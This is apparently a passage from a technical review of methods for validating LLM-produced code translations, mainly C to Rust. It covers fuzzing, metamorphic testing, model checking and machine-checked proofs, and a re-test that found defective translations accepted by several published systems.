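Differential testing across languages also needs a way to pass data between them. *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLOURINE, which translates C and Go to Rust. Its fuzzer generates inputs in Rust, converts them to JSON and passes them to the original code. It then compares the two versions' return values and all the data they changed. FLOURINE accepts a translation if five minutes of fuzzing reveal no difference.

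With GPT-4o, the best of five models, FLOURINE accepted translations for 47.3% of 408 pieces of code from seven open-source projects. The fuzzer's inputs executed 97% of lines on average, far more than most provided tests do. But Eniser and colleagues left out code that uses files, networks or concurrency. FLOURINE also rejects even correct translations if the fuzzer can't convert their data types.

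### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing makes a change with a known effect and checks that the result changes as expected. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, apply this to the source program. Their tool makes small edits that should not affect behaviour, such as renaming a variable or adding a loop that never runs. A model then translates each variant from CUDA to OpenMP, which also supports parallel code, but on a wider range of hardware. If a translation compiles, the tool runs it and the original program on the same generated inputs and compares their outputs.

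In one case, the tool had added two unused variables to a simulation of nerve cells. The model correctly removed them, but it also removed the next line, `ref_time -= dt;`, which counts down the pause after a cell fires. The translation passed on three of the developers' own inputs, the largest with 500,000 cells and 50 time steps, but failed on a generated input with only 1,280 cells and one time step.

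The study covers 16 scientific programs and three models. One model's translations of `winograd`, a program for image convolution, compiled 94% of the time, but none were correct. The same model's translations of `cross`, which multiplies vectors, all compiled and were correct.

Some of the other low scores are less reliable. For three programs, including the nerve-cell simulation, the original CUDA code failed its own correctness check on some generated inputs where the translation passed. A translation has to match the original on every input to count as correct, so these cases could be false failures.

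A failed variant shows that the model is sensitive to irrelevant details, but not that its translation of the unedited program is wrong, so the method is more useful for evaluating a translator than for checking one finished translation. It also takes a lot of processor time. Ludwig and colleagues used two and a half hours on each of 1,583 variants, almost 4,000 hours in total.

### Symbolic execution and model checking

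Besides generating test inputs, symbolic execution can compare two programs. A tool gives both programs the same unknown input, works out a formula for the result along each path, and looks for differences between the formulas. In `sum_to`, each possible number of loop iterations is a separate path, and the error first appears on the path with 65,536 iterations, so a tool that stops earlier will not find it.

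*RustAssure* (2025) presents a tool of this kind for C and Rust. The tool judged 25 of 31 functions translated by FLOURINE to be equivalent to their originals, while FLOURINE's fuzzer passed only 10. The fuzzer crashed on many of the functions, so its lower count doesn't show that it found more errors. In a separate test on 20 faulty functions, unsupported data types caused 14 of the fuzzer's failures.

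Bounded model checking cuts off each loop in a program after k iterations and turns the result into a logical formula. A solver then looks for an input that violates an assertion, such as the requirement that two functions return the same number. If it finds none, there is no violation within the bound. With k = 14, the Rust version of `sum_to` passes because it returns the correct sum for small n. The result is exhaustive if the checker also verifies that no loop would continue past the bound, but for `sum_to` that would require more than four billion iterations.

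*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) combines these methods in a system that translates C, C++ and Go to Rust. To get an oracle, the system compiles the source program to WebAssembly, a low-level language, and uses fixed rules to convert the result into a second, almost unreadable Rust version. The table shows how many of 520 C programs passed each stage when Claude 2 did the translating.

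| Stage | Programs |
|---|---|
| Compiled | 339 |
| Passed random testing (up to 120 seconds) | 209 |
| Passed bounded model checking | 193 |
| Passed exhaustive model checking | 15 |

The last drop is mostly due to loops, not translation errors. 86% of the programs that the model checker failed to verify contained a loop over an input. Even the exhaustive check misses some inputs, because VERT tries lists only up to the length in a sample call.

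### Proof

A proof can cover any number of iterations. Suppose someone corrects the translation by doing the multiplication in 64 bits:

```rust
fn sum_to(n: u32) -> u32 {
    (n as u64 * (n as u64 + 1) / 2) as u32
}
```

Let N be the value of n when the C function starts. Before each iteration of its loop,

s + n(n + 1)/2 = N(N + 1)/2.

The total s + n(n + 1)/2 equals N(N + 1)/2 at the start, when s is 0 and n is N. Each iteration adds n to s and reduces n(n + 1)/2 by n, so the total stays the same. The loop ends when n is 0, which leaves s = N(N + 1)/2. Both functions then keep only the last 32 bits of this number, so they agree on every input.

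Proofs like this used to take a lot of human work. In the VERT paper, Yang and colleagues tried to write proofs for five programs by hand and succeeded with three. One of them, a 15-line function that reads a number from text, needed 92 lines of specification and proof.

AI agents can now write many of these proofs. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) compile both programs to the intermediate code that C and Rust compilers share. An agent then tries to prove that the Rust program can do only what the C program can do, which is the definition of correctness given earlier for concurrent programs. The proof assistant Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent.

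They tested their tool, R2C2, on new GPT-6 Sol translations of 519 short C programs from VERT's collection, and ran VERT and RustAssure on the same translations.

| Result | R2C2 | VERT | RustAssure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 486 | 158 | 147 |
| Reported a difference | 26 | 132 | 74 |
| No result | 7 | 229 | 298 |

VERT reported differences for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and none of these was a real error. In 65 cases, VERT had called the function with invalid input, such as an array with the wrong length.

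Only three of R2C2's own 26 counterexamples were real errors. One C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer, so a string of 2³² + 3 characters appears to have three, and the program reads only those. The Rust version truncates the length in the same way but then goes through the whole string and crashes. In the other two cases, the Rust version crashes when memory runs out, while the C version receives a null pointer. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss these errors, though few users would run into them.

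The other 23 counterexamples involved undefined behaviour in the C program that became defined during compilation. For example, the intermediate code may wrap around when a signed number overflows, and R2C2 then requires the Rust program to do the same. Kim and colleagues had to find these false alarms by hand.

A proof also depends on things that Rocq does not check, including R2C2's description of the intermediate code, its models of library functions, and the compilers. The researchers also decided by hand which inputs each function should accept, and a proof does not cover the inputs they excluded.

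R2C2 took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 per program on average, but the programs averaged only 13 lines. For a 312-line image library, the agent took 12.6 hours to verify the function that reads files and 7 hours to verify the one that writes them. Large programs will therefore still depend mainly on testing.

### A re-test of eleven translation systems

Hassnain used differential testing to check translations that other researchers had already released. The study first surveys 34 systems that use a language model to translate C to Rust and report a success rate from an automatic check. In 25 of them, the repair loop runs the translation on inputs, but only six of those report results on held-out inputs. Only one system, Heimdall, has tested its check on translations known to be wrong.

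Hassnain could run both the original C and the released Rust translations for eleven systems, and all eleven had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, counting each faulty piece of code once, however many inputs exposed it. Of these, 93 were outright errors, which cause wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. For instance, the search in one spatial index never looks below the top level.

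The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126. In 81 of those 86 cases, the checks never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. Three of the other five are the SACTOR, RustMap and C2SaferRust `head` cases.

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted | Planted bugs caught by the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | At least 78% (whole numbers), 60% (arrays and decimals) |
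| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | Not reported |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | No verdict recorded | Not reported |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | No verdict recorded | 91% |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | No verdict recorded | Not reported |

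Fixed scripts generated nearly all the inputs. For whole numbers, they used the smallest and largest values in the range, powers of two and the numbers next to them, and some values in between. For command-line programs, they combined options with empty, binary and very large files.

The rules on undefined behaviour and invalid input described earlier excluded 12 of 180 candidate defects. Hassnain excluded another three for operations such as printing a negative number in a format meant for positive ones. Hassnain wrote the rules for those three after seeing the cases, which leaves some room for judgement, but three cases hardly affect the total. Four more candidates were hangs or failed builds, and Hassnain could not confirm a cause for one other.

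The last column of the table shows how well the re-test found errors, measured with the planted bugs described earlier. The figure for C2SaferRust is low, so the inputs may have missed many real defects there. Each defect that Hassnain did find has a confirmed cause in the Rust code, so the counts are minimums for the translations tested.

### How defective translations got through

VERT's model checker accepted 21 defective translations because it never got as far as comparing the two programs. A simplified harness shows how this can happen:

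```rust
let n: u32 = kani::any();
kani::assume(n < 2);
kani::assume(n == 12);
assert!(translation(n) == original(n));
```

The first line stands for every possible number, and the next two discard the numbers that fail a condition. No number is both below 2 and equal to 12, so the checker has nothing left to test and reports no violation, whatever the two functions do. VERT's released harness runs the translation on 12 and then lets the oracle use only 0 or 1, so execution never reaches the assertion. Execution never reached it in any of the 90 passes that VERT's records list for bounded model checking.

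A working assertion would still have missed at least one of the 21 errors, the one in the hexagonal number function discussed earlier. That function computes n² instead of n(2n − 1), and the two formulas give the same result for 0 and 1.

VERT's released command for random testing only replays saved inputs, and only two of 506 programs come with any. VERT's records don't show whether its developers used this command or real fuzzing, so their original check may have been better. But real fuzzing would not have solved the problem. When Hassnain fuzzed 36 defective functions for 30 seconds each, the fuzzer reported failures in 24, but only six of those were real differences on valid inputs.

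FLOURINE's fuzzer worked, but some of the wrong files ended up in the release. One C function combines four bytes into a 32-bit number by shifting the second, third and fourth bytes left by 8, 16 and 24 bits. The Rust version shifts each byte while it is still an 8-bit number, which has no effect here, so it returns the sum of the four bytes. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C function returns 775,475,992 and the Rust version returns 337.

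The fuzzer had rejected this file and the other five defective ones. In each case, FLOURINE's release contains the first attempt instead of the accepted one. The same mix-up affects 20 of the 286 released files that Hassnain tested. The reported success rate could still be right, but anyone who downloads the files gets some translations that the fuzzer rejected.

In C2SaferRust's version of `tail`, the command that prints the end of a file, `tail -c 3` prints the last three lines instead of the last three bytes. The Rust code stores the `-c` option in a new local variable, but the rest of the program reads a global variable that never changes. C2SaferRust's log lists this rewrite as passing, but in Hassnain's re-run the released code failed two of 27 tests, one because of this defect. It is unclear why the original run passed.

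Syzygy's file compressor, mentioned earlier, passed a million random tests but fails on an empty input. The translation lost the effect of a C loop that always runs at least once, even when there is nothing to compress. *Syzygy* (2024) says the tests, which used more than 20 GB of data, gave "high confidence" that the translation was correct. By the earlier formula, they rule out a failure rate above about three in a million, but only among inputs that the generator can produce.

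ACTOR, a system tested on programs from the US defence research agency DARPA, often made mistakes in reading numbers. Rust's standard function is stricter than those of C:

| Text | C (`strtol`) | Rust (`parse::<i32>`) |
|---|---|---|
| `"12"` | 12 | 12 |
| `" 12"` | 12 | Error |
| `"3.14"` | 3 | Error |

About half the 57 defects in ACTOR's translations are of this kind. They account for all the differences in 14 of the 26 defective translations that ACTOR counted as correct. Another nine crash on missing values or on text that is not valid UTF-8. A leading space is common in tables with aligned columns, though someone might call `3.14` malformed when a program expects a whole number.

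ACTOR's verdicts came from held-out tests, so keeping tests out of the repair loop was not enough to prevent these errors. In both ACTOR and FLOURINE, comparing all the outputs caught errors whenever the inputs exposed them. When Hassnain reran 1,129 of ACTOR's recorded inputs and compared every output, defects appeared only in translations that ACTOR had rejected. FLOURINE's fuzzer, which also compares complete results, had rejected every defective file that Hassnain found.

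### How far the results generalise

The re-test covers only systems with enough released code to run, and the other 23 could be better or worse. Ranking the eleven by these results would be unfair, since Hassnain had more chances to find faults where researchers had released more. PtrTrans released its translation for only one of 16 projects, and SACTOR did not release the translations behind its main results.

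About 13% of the translations tested had a defect, but this figure depends heavily on which systems had the most code available, so it isn't a failure rate for C-to-Rust translation in general. The inputs were also deliberately awkward, so the results don't show how often a user would see an error.

VERT strongly influences the main finding, contributing 48 of the 81 accepted translations that no check had compared on an exposing input. Without VERT, the figure is 33 of 38 (87%), so the pattern remains, but ACTOR supplies most of the cases.

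Of the 160 defects, 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. These still count as errors under the definition of equivalence, but a user whose data is always well formed might never notice them. Excluding them would not change the conclusion, because 56 of the 86 accepted translations contain at least one outright error.

Many of the translations are also old. VERT's date from 2024, and 48 of the 305 functions that Hassnain tested had defects. Kim and colleagues confirmed only three errors in 519 new translations from the same collection. The two studies used different methods and slightly different sets of programs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that newer models make far fewer mistakes on short functions.

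An AI assistant sorted the differences into defects and decided which to exclude. A human author then labelled 12 cases without seeing the assistant's labels. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed about whether to count two of the 12 cases. The total of 160 could therefore change somewhat if other people applied the same rules.

### Four recommendations and their cost

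Hassnain recommends four practices for anyone who reports a success rate.

1. Compare every output with the source program's, on inputs that the repair loop never used.
2. Check that a verifier actually reaches its assertion.
3. Release exactly the translations that the check accepted.
4. Test the check itself and report the results.

For large programs, such as the interpreters that Reboot translated, producing the new inputs takes the most work. For a short function, a script can generate them, and most of the work is converting data between the languages and excluding invalid inputs.

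A researcher can check whether the verifier reached the assertion by replacing it with one that is always false and running the verifier again. If the verifier still reports success, it never reached the assertion. At VERT's limit of 120 seconds per program, repeating this check for all 520 C programs would take at most about 17 hours of computer time.

The third takes almost no extra work if the harness saves each translation together with its verdict. Saving them together would have prevented FLOURINE's mix-up. The third is harder for companies, which may not be able to publish the original code or its translation.

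The fourth can be slow, because the check has to run again for every planted bug. With FLOURINE's five-minute limit, the 632 bugs that Hassnain planted in its translations would take up to 53 hours. But ten bugs would take less than an hour and are enough to reveal a check that compares nothing. VERT's released model-checking harness would have missed every bug that only changed an output.
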